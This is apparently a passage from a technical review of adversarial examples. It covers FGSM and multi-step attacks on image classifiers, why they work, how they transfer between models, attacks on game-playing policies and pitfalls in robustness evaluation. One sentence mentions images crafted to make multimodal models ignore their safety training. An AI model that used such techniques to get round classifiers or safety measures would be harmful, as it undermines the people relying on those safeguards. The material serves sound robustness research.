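The MNIST budget is a quarter of the brightness range, about eight times 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the altered digits. That is a fair reason to count the misclassifications as errors, but the error rates don't show how well the attack works with small budgets. The panda example shows that a tiny step can work on a large network, but it is only one image.

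The RBF network provides a contrast because it is far from linear, with units that respond only to inputs close to a stored centre. FGSM still fooled it on more than half the digits, but the network's average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 per cent, against 60.6 per cent on unaltered digits. Given images of random noise, it never assigned a class a probability above one half, whereas a maxout network did so for 98.35 per cent of them. This fits the linear explanation, since a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the data. Non-linearity did not lead to a practical defence, because every model Goodfellow and colleagues made non-linear enough to resist the attack also fitted its training data badly.

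"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests whether adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets by moving one image of a 4 along the FGSM direction, over a wide range of positive and negative ε, and plotting a maxout network's ten logits. The logits follow straight segments, and the wrong labels persist over long unbroken ranges of ε. The straight segments prove little, because a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction. The long ranges are better evidence against isolated pockets, although they come from a single input.

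Another possibility was that each network has its own quirks, which would average out over many networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and combined their predictions. An attack on the whole group still produced a 91.1 per cent error rate.

### Whether larger images are easier to attack

The shift εmn doesn't account for the score that the attacker has to overcome. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the ordinary score $w \cdot x$ also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio of the shift to the score stays constant.

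Tanay and Griffin tested this with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by as wide a gap as it can. They trained it to tell MNIST 3s from 7s at the original 28 by 28 pixels, and again on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both versions misclassified 2.7 per cent of unaltered test digits. To make them misclassify 99 per cent, Tanay and Griffin needed perturbations with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both lengths correspond to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

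The objection depends on the weights being aligned with the images. A linear classifier trained on these digits learns weights that look like the average 3 minus the average 7, so the products $w_i x_i$ tend to reinforce one another and the score grows as $n$. If the weights are unrelated to the image, the products mostly cancel and the score grows only as $\sqrt{n}$.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues study that second situation, which is where every network starts, in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Programmers usually draw a neuron's initial weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps signals at the same scale from layer to layer. The average weight magnitude m then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so εmn grows as $\sqrt{n}$ instead of n. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many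 coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same ε would shift the score 7 times as far. The ordinary score stays about the same size, so the larger image is easier to attack.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that untrained deep ReLU networks follow the same rule. The derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Adding connections creates more paths but also makes the initial weights smaller. These effects cancel, so the gradient's L2 norm depends neither on the image size nor on how the layers connect. When a gradient of fixed L2 norm is spread over n coordinates, its L1 norm grows as $\sqrt{n}$, and so does the predicted gain from FGSM. The predicted gain from FGM grows at the same rate, because an L2 budget that permits the same typical change per pixel also grows as $\sqrt{n}$.

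The proof assumes that the weights are independent, which is no longer true once training begins. It also excludes residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. To test whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained convolutional networks at each size. The average L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, and the networks became more vulnerable, while their accuracy on unaltered images did not change. As training went on, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a network's gradients may return towards their initial values away from its training data.

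So enlarging the images made convolutional networks more vulnerable but made no difference to a linear SVM. Regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting fine detail in its training data, probably explains much of this difference. Tanay and Griffin note that their SVM would have made fewer errors with less regularisation, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the growth in vulnerability with image size flattened and then disappeared as they trained more strongly against PGD. High-dimensional inputs seem to make ordinary networks easier to attack, but training can remove the effect.

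Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways, and the average gradient norm almost completely determined how vulnerable each one was to PGD. This is strong evidence that the gradient at the starting point accounts for most of a network's vulnerability, at least at their budget of 0.5 per cent of the pixel range. The customary budget of 8/255 is about six times larger, and a linear approximation gets worse with distance.

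### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem in 10,000 dimensions that has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and to weight all 5,000 pixels on the right about equally. With weights of 1, a white image scores 2,500 above the boundary and the L1 norm of the weights is 5,000, so FGSM needs ε = 0.5 to reach the boundary. A perturbation that large turns the right half mid-grey, and a person would also hesitate over the label. Linearity and high dimension are therefore not sufficient for adversarial examples to exist, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues claimed.

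Images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, and Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary between classes can tilt along a direction with little variation. Such a boundary still puts nearly every image on the correct side, but it passes much closer to all of them. In one of their examples, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2 per cent of the data, so test accuracy would barely change. But the typical distance to the boundary falls to about a sixth, so an attacker would need a perturbation only a sixth as long.

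Overfitting can produce this tilt. When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5 per cent of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise, an SVM without regularisation fitted every noise image by tilting its boundary 87 degrees away from the line that best separates the class averages. Faint, noise-like perturbations, much like those that fool GoogLeNet, then changed the SVM's predictions. With regularisation, the tilt was about 3 degrees. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation raised the tilt from 4 to 83 degrees, and the test error was lowest at an intermediate tilt.

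Tanay and Griffin suspect that a non-linear version of the same tilt affects deep networks, but their experiments cover only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. The gradient, which is roughly perpendicular to the boundary, would then point towards other realistic images instead of into regions that contain none.

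Boundary tilting is an alternative to the linear explanation of why small adversarial perturbations exist, but it gives no reason to doubt that one gradient step will find them. A tilted boundary can be flat, and in that case the gradient points straight at it.

### How constant the gradient must be

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the gradient of each logit is constant within a piece and jumps at the boundaries between pieces. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a method for finding every piece along a straight line between two inputs. They applied it to the lines between test images and their FGSM versions, using only images for which the attack had changed the predicted label.

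These lines crossed many joins, whereas they would cross none if the linear explanation required an image and its adversarial version to share one piece. They also crossed more joins than lines of the same length in random directions. For normally trained networks on one of the two datasets, the median ratio of adversarial to random crossings was 1.36, with the middle half of the images between 0.99 and 1.76. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that adversarial examples lie in unusually non-linear directions and that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false.

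They acknowledge, however, that the explanation does not need a shared piece, because many pieces with nearly the same slope would work as well. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the step, and found an average error of more than 250 per cent. This is a more serious objection than the number of pieces, because it rules out a nearly constant gradient over the whole step in these networks.

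The attack can succeed even so. The exact change in the loss is the sum of the slopes that the input meets along the line:

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) - L(\theta, x, y) = \int_0^1 \nabla_x L(\theta, x + t\delta, y) \cdot \delta \; dt .$$

FGSM and FGM choose δ from the gradient at t = 0. The loss rises if the gradients along the step have a positive dot product with δ on average, and the label changes if the rise is large enough. If the gradient keeps its direction but becomes three and a half times as long, the error is 250 per cent and the attack is stronger than predicted. A gradient that turns away from δ could produce the same error and make the attack fail. An average error does not distinguish between these cases, so Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurement refutes a strict version of the linear explanation but does not show whether the gradient stays aligned with the step.

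Their results for robust networks are harder to reconcile with the phrase "too linear". Networks trained against PGD, or with DiffAI, which trains on provable bounds, had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. If linearity alone made networks vulnerable, these should have been the easiest to fool. The steepness of the loss matters more, because if the loss is very straight but nearly flat, a step of size ε changes it little.

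Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, measured alignment more directly while studying whether black-box attacks can reuse an old gradient estimate after the input has moved. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, the true gradients at successive steps of a multi-step attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They remained correlated even when a single step was as long as a typical total budget. This supports the idea that the starting gradient remains a useful guide. It does not show how much the gradient's direction changes along an FGSM line, because the attack followed a different path, based on estimated gradients. Small turns can also add up. If ten successive turns each had a cosine of 0.9 and were unrelated to one another, the first and last gradients would have a cosine of only about 0.35.

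A one-step attack can succeed even when many of the gradient signs it uses are wrong. Ilyas and colleagues ran FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05, using the correct gradient sign for a randomly chosen 20 per cent of the coordinates and random signs for the rest, so about 60 per cent of the signs were correct. The attack still made the classifier mislabel more than 60 per cent of the images.

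The linear explanation accounts for this result. If the gradient entries are equal in size, the known signs contribute 20 per cent of FGSM's full predicted gain, and the random ones almost cancel out. On an image with 268,203 coordinates, the input size of Inception v3, the known signs contribute more than a hundred times as much as the random ones typically do. The corrupted step therefore has about the same predicted gain as a perfect FGSM step with ε = 0.01. However, the experiment's ε of 0.05 was large, about 13/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. At the 4/255 that is common for ImageNet, the same corrupted step would be equivalent to a perfect one of only 0.8/255.

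### Proofs for networks with random weights

For networks with random weights, theorists can prove that the gradient stays nearly constant over the whole step. According to Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Daniely and Shacham had already proved that gradient descent with many steps finds adversarial examples in random ReLU networks whose layers shrink rapidly. Bubeck and colleagues showed that one step is enough in much wider networks. They consider a network with k hidden neurons and a single output,

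$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j \, \psi(w_j \cdot x),$$

and treat the sign of f(x) as the predicted class. Each $a_j$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, each weight vector $w_j$ has independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/n, and ψ is the activation function. The input x has length $\sqrt{n}$, so its typical coordinate has size 1.

Their theorem for smooth activations requires ψ to be non-constant and both ψ and its derivative to have bounded slopes. Choose a failure probability γ. There are constants $C_1$ to $C_4$, which depend only on ψ, such that if

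$$k \ge C_1 \log^3(1/\gamma) \quad \text{and} \quad n \ge C_2 \log(k/\gamma)\log(1/\gamma),$$

then with probability at least 1 − γ the single step $\delta = \eta \nabla f(x)$ reverses the sign of f. Here η has magnitude $C_3\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}$ and the opposite sign to f(x), and δ has an L2 length of at most $C_4\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}$. That limit does not grow with n, whereas the length of the input grows as $\sqrt{n}$, so the perturbation becomes relatively smaller as the dimension rises. With 3,072 coordinates, a step of length 1 is less than 2 per cent of the length of the input.

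The proof rests on three estimates, each of which holds with high probability:

- **The output is small.** The random signs $a_j$ make the k terms largely cancel, so after division by $\sqrt{k}$ the output has a size of about 1, whatever n is.
- **The gradient is not small.** Its length is also about 1. In a linear function, a step of length about 1 would therefore be enough to bring the output to zero.
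- **The gradient changes slowly.** In any one fixed direction, the curvature of f is about 1/n. The largest curvature over all directions is greater, about $1/\sqrt{n}$ up to logarithmic factors. Over a step of length 1 the gradient therefore changes by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

A short lemma combines these estimates. If the gradient changes by at most 10 per cent of its length within reach of the step, the change in output is within 10 per cent of the predicted amount, so an attacker who aims slightly past zero will reverse the output's sign. Bubeck and colleagues describe the result as a theoretical confirmation of the linear explanation. They prove it for FGM's direction, but their bound on the gradient covers every direction around x, so a somewhat longer sign step should also work.

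ReLU complicates the last estimate because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 and its curvature is undefined at the jump. Bubeck and colleagues instead bound the change in the gradient directly. Their proof requires more neurons than input coordinates, by a factor of about $\log^2 n$, but not exponentially many. With so many neurons, the few that switch on or off during the step hardly affect the total.

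Bubeck and colleagues note that for ReLU networks, the fixed direction $\sum_j a_j w_j$ works for every typical input, so the attacker does not need the gradient at x. The gradient is the same sum restricted to the neurons active at x, which are about half of the total. By a quick calculation, the cosine between the two directions is about 0.71, so the fixed direction has about 71 per cent of the gradient's predicted gain at the same L2 length.

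*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed number of layers. A step along the gradient direction again reverses the sign, and its length relative to the input is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$, where δ is now the failure probability. The constant grows exponentially with the number of layers. Some limit on depth is unavoidable, because the paper also proves that a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a power of n can compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples because it gives almost every input the same output.

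The multi-layer theorem applies only to very large networks. Its proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least $(C \ell \log d_{\max})^{240 \ell} \log(1/\delta)$ units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, $d_{\max}$ is the largest layer width and C is an unspecified constant. For one hidden layer of about 3,000 units and C = 1, the first factor is roughly $8^{240}$, a number with 217 digits. Bartlett and colleagues did not try to minimize the exponent, so the effect may well appear in networks of ordinary size, but the theorem does not prove that it does.

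Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit on width and allowed a broader class of activations. They worked out the joint distribution of the output before and after the gradient step, rather than proving that the network is nearly linear around x. So even for random networks, near-linearity is one way to prove the result but not the only one.

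A network with random weights has not learned anything, so reversing the sign of its output does not cause an error in any meaningful sense. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, which invalidates the cancellation arguments in these proofs. It also tends to push correct scores further from the boundary, which hinders an attacker, but it can make the gradient steeper, which helps. The theorems do not determine which effect is larger. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear as they train. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments suggest that large gradients persist after ordinary training, while Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements suggest that near-constant gradients do not. Researchers therefore have to measure how far a single step falls short on a trained network by comparing it with attacks that recompute the gradient along the way.

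## How strong one-step attacks are beside multi-step ones

A one-step attack sets its direction once and moves the input the full distance the budget allows. A multi-step attack such as PGD can change direction along the way, or turn back when the loss starts to fall. How much weaker the one-step attack is depends on how the slope of the loss changes within the budget.

### Overshoot and turning gradients

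The linear approximation behind FGSM and FGM leaves out curvature. With the next term of the expansion included, moving a fraction t of the full step δ changes the loss by

$$L(\theta, x + t\delta, y) - L(\theta, x, y) \approx t \, g \cdot \delta + \frac{t^2}{2} \, \delta^\top H \delta ,$$

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The first term is the predicted gain. Doubling the budget doubles the predicted gain but quadruples the curvature term. If that term is negative, the loss rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls, and a long enough step ends with a lower loss than it started with.

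Suppose the loss changes by $d - 2d^2$ along the attack direction, and the full step is $d = 1$. The slope at the start is 1, so the linear approximation predicts a rise of 1, but the full step lowers the loss by 1. Stopping at $d = 0.25$ would raise the loss by 0.125, the maximum in this direction. A multi-step attack with steps of 0.1 would reach 0.3, where the slope is negative, then alternate between 0.2 and 0.3, with a gain of 0.12 at either point. A one-step attacker can also avoid the overshoot by trying several lengths in the same direction, which takes one extra forward pass per length and no new gradient.

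Cross-entropy alone cannot cause an overshoot. If the logits are linear in the input, the loss is convex in the input, so the step raises it by at least as much as under the linear approximation. An overshoot therefore requires the logits to be nonlinear along the step, which in a ReLU network happens where the step crosses from one linear piece to another.

The gradient can also change direction as the input moves. For example, with two coordinates, an L-infinity budget of 1 and a loss that changes by $\delta_1 + 0.2\,\delta_2 - \delta_1 \delta_2$, the gradient at the start is (1, 0.2). FGSM therefore moves to (1, 1) and gains 0.2 instead of the predicted 1.2. A multi-step attack with steps of 0.25 first moves to (0.25, 0.25), where the gradient is (0.75, −0.05). It then reverses the second coordinate and reaches (1, −1) after six steps in total, with a gain of 1.8. Changing the step length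 would not close the gap, because the one-step attack can gain at most 0.36 along its original line.

FGM falls short by less than FGSM in this example. With an L2 budget of 1, it gains 0.83 out of a possible 1.2 or so. It does better because it moves the second coordinate only a fifth as far as the first, whereas FGSM moves every coordinate by the full amount, including those with slopes so small that their signs easily flip.

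### Measured gaps on ordinary networks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked Inception v3 on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, with budgets ε from 2 to 128 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. They compared FGSM with a basic iterative method (PGD without a random start) that took steps of one brightness level. Even at the smallest budgets, FGSM halved the network's accuracy. Larger budgets made little difference up to ε = 32. Accuracy fell to nearly zero only as ε approached 128, where the perturbation makes the image unrecognisable to people as well.

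A flat curve like this is hard to explain if the attack uses its budget well, since anything an attacker can do with ε = 2 is also possible with ε = 32. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give figures for both one-step and multi-step attacks, including a targeted pair that aims for the class the model considers least likely:

| Attack on Inception v3 | Steps at ε = 16 | Accuracy, ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
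|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Basic iterative | 20 | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| One-step, least likely class | 1 | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 20 | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The FGSM row comes from a separately trained copy of the network, with 76.8 per cent accuracy on unaltered images, compared with about 78 per cent for the others. The last two rows give the cleanest comparison, because the two attacks use the same loss and differ only in how often they recompute the gradient. At ε = 2, accuracy under the two attacks differs by less than 8 percentage points. At ε = 16, the network still classifies 29.5 per cent of the images correctly under the single-step attack, but only 0.7 per cent under the iterative one.

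The one-step attack on the least likely class also did worse at ε = 16 than at ε = 8. The 2.3-point difference is too large to be chance, which would account for only a few tenths of a percentage point with 50,000 images, and a deeper version of the network showed the same reversal. The cause is probably overshoot, where some images that a step of 8 levels would have pushed over the boundary end up back on the correct side after a step of 16.

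More steps helped much less when the attack only pushed away from the true label. At ε = 16, the basic iterative method left the true label as the network's first choice for 25.9 per cent of images and among its first five for 28.8 per cent, so the true label ranked second to fifth for only 2.9 per cent. The attack seems to have moved most images far from their true class and the rest barely at all. The cross-entropy gradient vanishes when predictions are very confident, which could produce this pattern, and a targeted loss avoids that problem. This explanation is an inference from the accuracy figures.

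Carlini and Wagner instead measured how small a perturbation each attack needs. For every image they searched for the smallest ε that worked, so FGSM did not have to take too long a step. They counted an attack as a failure only if no ε produced the chosen label. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the average perturbation sizes cover successful attacks only.

| Network and target class | FGSM success | Average ε | Iterative success | Average ε |
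|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random target | 42% | 0.26 | 100% | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, random target | 51% | 0.029 | 100% | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest target | 1% | 0.34 | 100% | 0.023 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 100% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, random target | 2% | 0.064 | 99% | 0.01 |
| ImageNet, least likely target | 0% | none | 98% | 0.03 |

On ImageNet, the two attacks tie at 0.004 when any wrong label counts as success. They may still differ, because 0.004 is about 1/255, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store. When the attacker needs one particular class out of a thousand, FGSM almost never succeeds at any step length. This means the step's direction is wrong as well, so overshoot is not the main problem for targeted attacks.

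Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from each of the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 to an adversarial version found by their own iterative attack. The target class's logit changed almost linearly along these lines, with a correlation above 0.9. A single step could therefore have reached those adversarial examples, but the gradient at the original image does not reliably point towards them.

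These comparisons all use L-infinity budgets. For L2, Carlini and Wagner did not test FGM, but they did test DeepFool, an iterative attack. To cause any misclassification, DeepFool needed perturbations with an average L2 length of 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet, against 0.17 and 0.32 for Carlini and Wagner's own attack. DeepFool can adjust its direction at each step, yet its CIFAR-10 perturbations were still five times as long as necessary. FGM's perturbations are therefore probably much longer than necessary too, though how much longer is uncertain.

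Undefended models have not become more robust since 2016. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports results for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with written descriptions and can classify photographs from a dataset it wasn't trained on. AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255 left CLIP with at most 0.08 per cent accuracy on each of 14 datasets. Almost every image therefore has an adversarial example within that budget, so if a one-step attack left more images correctly classified, nearly all the difference would be due to the attack failing to find those examples.

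### Transfer to other models

An attacker without access to a model's weights can compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. The linear explanation gives a reason to expect this. If g is the substitute's loss gradient and g′ is the target's, an FGSM step computed on the substitute changes the target's loss by about $\varepsilon \, g' \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g)$. The two gradients need not agree closely, since the experiment with randomly corrupted gradient signs showed that getting about 60 per cent of the signs right can be enough on a large image.

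Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same data all resemble a linear classifier trained on that data, and so should make the same mistakes. They created adversarial digits with a deep maxout network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier, which is linear, and a shallow RBF network, which is not. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. When the maxout and RBF networks were both wrong, they did so 54.3 per cent of the time.

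If the nine wrong digits were equally likely, two unrelated classifiers would agree about 11 per cent of the time. But some digits are more easily confused, such as 4 with 9, which would raise the agreement between any two classifiers and may explain part of the RBF network's 54.3 per cent. The softmax classifier's agreement was 30 points higher, which is better evidence for a shared linear component. Across all adversarial digits, including those the second model still classified correctly, the softmax classifier gave the same answer as the maxout network 54.6 per cent of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0 per cent of the time.

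Results from their ensemble of twelve maxout networks also suggested that attacks transfer easily. An FGSM attack computed on one member produced an error rate of 87.9 per cent on the combined prediction, about three points lower than the rate from an attack on all twelve.

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether stronger attacks also transfer better. They used four ImageNet models: two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starting weights, a third with a different activation function, and Inception v4. For each attack they took 1,000 images at ε = 16, kept the ones that fooled the source model, and measured the share that also fooled another model. Depending on the pair of models, FGSM examples transferred in 47 to 59 per cent of cases and basic iterative examples in 30 to 46 per cent. The iterative least-likely-class attack fooled its source model almost every time, but its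 examples transferred in only 9 to 15 per cent of cases.

FGSM's advantage over the basic iterative method shrinks if the attacker does not filter the images first. Without filtering, the target's error rate averaged about 51 per cent for FGSM and 46 per cent for the basic iterative method over the twelve pairs of different models. These rates include images that the target would have misclassified anyway, about 22 per cent of the total. FGSM's advantage was clearer when an error counted only if the true label was missing from the model's top five predictions. By that measure, the error rate was 22 to 30 per cent for FGSM and 13 to 19 per cent for the basic iterative method, depending on the pair of models.

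Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the source model's parameters. The length of the perturbation may also affect transfer. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full 16 levels, whereas an iterative attack leaves a pixel short of that limit when the sign of its gradient flips between steps. Longer perturbations did transfer better in these experiments. Raising ε from 8 to 16 produced less than 1 per cent more examples that fooled the source model, but over 20 per cent more that also fooled the target.

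Photographing adversarial images is a similar test, because the attacker cannot compute gradients through the camera. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the cropped photographs. The network still misclassified a large fraction of them, although the researchers had not adapted the attack to the camera or carefully controlled the lighting. According to Yuan and colleagues, the FGSM images survived this process and the iterative ones did not, which fits the idea that repeated steps tune a perturbation to details that are easily lost.

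The 2016 ranking covers only two plain iterative attacks, so it does not show that multi-step attacks must transfer badly. Later attacks are designed to prevent the overfitting. MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM carry momentum from one step to the next, so one unusual gradient has less influence on the direction, and DI²-FGSM applies random changes to the image before computing each gradient. All three are multi-step attacks despite their names, and *AGFT* (2026) includes them in its tests of vision-language models. An attacker today would have little reason to prefer a single step for transfer unless computation were very scarce.

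The overfitting still occurs. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, describes it in images optimised to make multimodal models ignore their safety training. These images tend to rely on features specific to the model the attacker used, and so transfer poorly to other models.

### Attacks on game-playing policies

One-step attacks also work on reinforcement learning policies, which are functions that map what an agent observes to a choice of action. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies for four Atari games, trained with the algorithms DQN, TRPO and A3C. Each policy receives the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 input coordinates.

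A game has no true labels, so Huang and colleagues treated the action that the policy ranked highest as the correct one and took the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for that action. A DQN policy takes the action with the highest estimated value, and small changes to the input usually don't change that choice, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore used a softmax to turn the estimated values into probabilities when computing the attack, while the policy still chose its actions as before.

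The three budgets were matched by setting each to the size, in its own norm, of a perturbation that changes all d coordinates by ε. This gives an L-infinity budget of ε, an L2 budget of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ and an L1 budget of εd. With ε = 0.001, the L2 budget is about 0.17 and the L1 budget about 28, so the L1 attack could switch 28 pixels from black to white, or 0.1% of the input.

With that ε, the L-infinity attack cut the average score by half or more in many cases. The change is so small that it disappears when the image is stored with 8 bits per pixel, so an attacker would need to alter the numbers that enter the network rather than the screen image.

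At equal ε, the L1 attack did the most damage. In Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. Huang and colleagues matched the three budgets in a way that nests them. Every perturbation within the L-infinity budget also fits within the L2 budget, and every perturbation within the L2 budget fits within the L1 budget. The L1 attack's predicted gain can therefore never be smaller than that of the other two, which accounts for at least part of its advantage, so the result does not show that policies are especially sensitive to a few large changes.

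Perturbations computed on one policy also worked against others. They did less damage than direct attacks when the two policies were trained with the same algorithm, and less still when the algorithms differed, but in most games they still lowered the score considerably. With the L1 budget, transfer between algorithms was nearly as harmful as a direct attack in most cases, perhaps because an L1 perturbation can draw a fake ball in Pong, which would mislead any policy that plays the game.

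Huang and colleagues chose FGSM because it takes little computation, and acknowledged that this choice lowers the success rate somewhat. A small perturbation can therefore do at least as much damage to these policies as their results show.

### What a one-step test can establish

Accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and for a one-step attack the bound is often loose. Someone who tested Inception v3 at ε = 16 with only the one-step least-likely-class attack would report a robust accuracy of 29.5 per cent, but the true figure is at most 0.7 per cent.

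Carlini and colleagues say FGSM can be part of an evaluation but should never be the only attack. They point out that its inventors meant it to demonstrate the linearity of networks, not to measure robustness, and that many defences block it almost perfectly. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes one such defence, in which an ImageNet model trained on one-step attacks resisted them but remained vulnerable to multi-step ones.

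Carlini and colleagues' checklist also asks researchers to verify that multi-step attacks do better than one-step attacks. A multi-step attack can take the FGSM step first and keep that result if no later step improves on it, so a well-run one should never do worse. When it does, something has usually gone wrong. The step size may be too large, the code may contain a mistake, or the gradients may not lead to inputs the model gets wrong. The checklist suggests plotting the attacker's objective at each step for a single input. If the objective doesn't improve steadily, smaller steps may help. It also recommends doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate still rises, which would mean the attack needed more steps.

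The warning can be wrong. In the 2016 experiments on an undefended Inception v3, the basic iterative method beat FGSM only up to about ε = 48. Above that, FGSM did better because it ruined the image. The checklist item that a larger budget should always help the attacker also needs care with one-step attacks, since a fixed-length step can overshoot even on an ordinary model.

At the usual perturbation budgets, though, comparing one-step with multi-step attacks has exposed serious errors. SABRE, a defence published at a leading security conference in 2024, processes each input before classifying it. The best attacks on it were reported to succeed only 11 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noticed that accuracy was higher under 100-step PGD than under FGSM. On a speech dataset, the reported accuracy even rose with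 the strength of the attack, from 83.57 per cent with no attack to 91.21 per cent under FGSM and 95.68 per cent under 20-step PGD.

SABRE's evaluation code had replaced the gradient of the processing stage with a crude estimate. This is standard for stages that have no usable gradient, but SABRE's had one, so the estimate discarded information the attack needed. Carlini removed the estimate by changing one line, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0 per cent. The authors revised the code three times, and he broke each new version. In the last version, the gradient led away from the model's errors, so every additional step made the input easier to classify. Reversing the steps brought accuracy down to 4 per cent.

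A multi-step result that passes the comparison can still be inexact. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on adversarially trained models, using seven step sizes from twice the budget to a hundredth of it. With every step size, the loss levelled off below what their adaptive version of PGD reached. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) likewise describes PGD with a fixed step size and a single loss as often unreliable. It adds that attacks on vision-language models are much weaker when run with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, so a model tested at 16 bits to save memory can look more robust than it is.

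Recent evaluations mostly rely on multi-step attacks. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tests a defence for CLIP with PGD-10 and repeats the test with PGD-100 to check that the shorter attack was not too weak. It also uses AutoAttack and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. However, all of these attacks compute their perturbations on the undefended model. The extra steps can show that the attack on CLIP has converged, but not how well the defence would withstand an attacker who takes it into account. Carlini and colleagues consider attacks adapted to the defence the more important test, and see very limited value in results against attackers who ignore it.

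FGSM still appears in some test suites. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) tests a method for detecting adversarial images against seven attacks. Five of them, including FGSM, use a budget of 8/255. Including FGSM makes sense because a detector should also catch crude attacks. But the suite may be less varied than the number of attacks suggests, since it also contains PGD and the basic iterative method, which Carlini and colleagues call nearly identical apart from the random start.

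A one-step attack is most useful at the start of robustness testing. It takes one gradient per image, and failing it at a small budget is enough to show that a model is vulnerable. It also provides a baseline that any multi-step attack should beat. Comparing the predicted gain in the loss with the actual change gives a quick measure of local linearity, meaning how well the value and gradient at the starting point describe the loss within the budget. Needing little computation matters even more in adversarial training, which runs an attack at every update.

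## Training on one-step examples and what it penalises

FGSM needs only one input gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues could attack every training image afresh at every update. They trained on a mixture of two losses, one for the original image and one for its FGSM version:

$$\tilde L(\theta, x, y) = \alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1 - \alpha)\, L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big).$$

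They set α to 0.5 in all their experiments and did not explore other values. One update has five steps:

1. Run the batch forward and compute the clean loss.
2. Run the backward pass all the way to the input, which gives the gradient for the weights and the input gradient together.
3. Add ε times the sign of the input gradient to each image.
4. Run the altered batch forward and backward to get a second gradient for the weights.
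5. Average the two weight gradients and update the weights.

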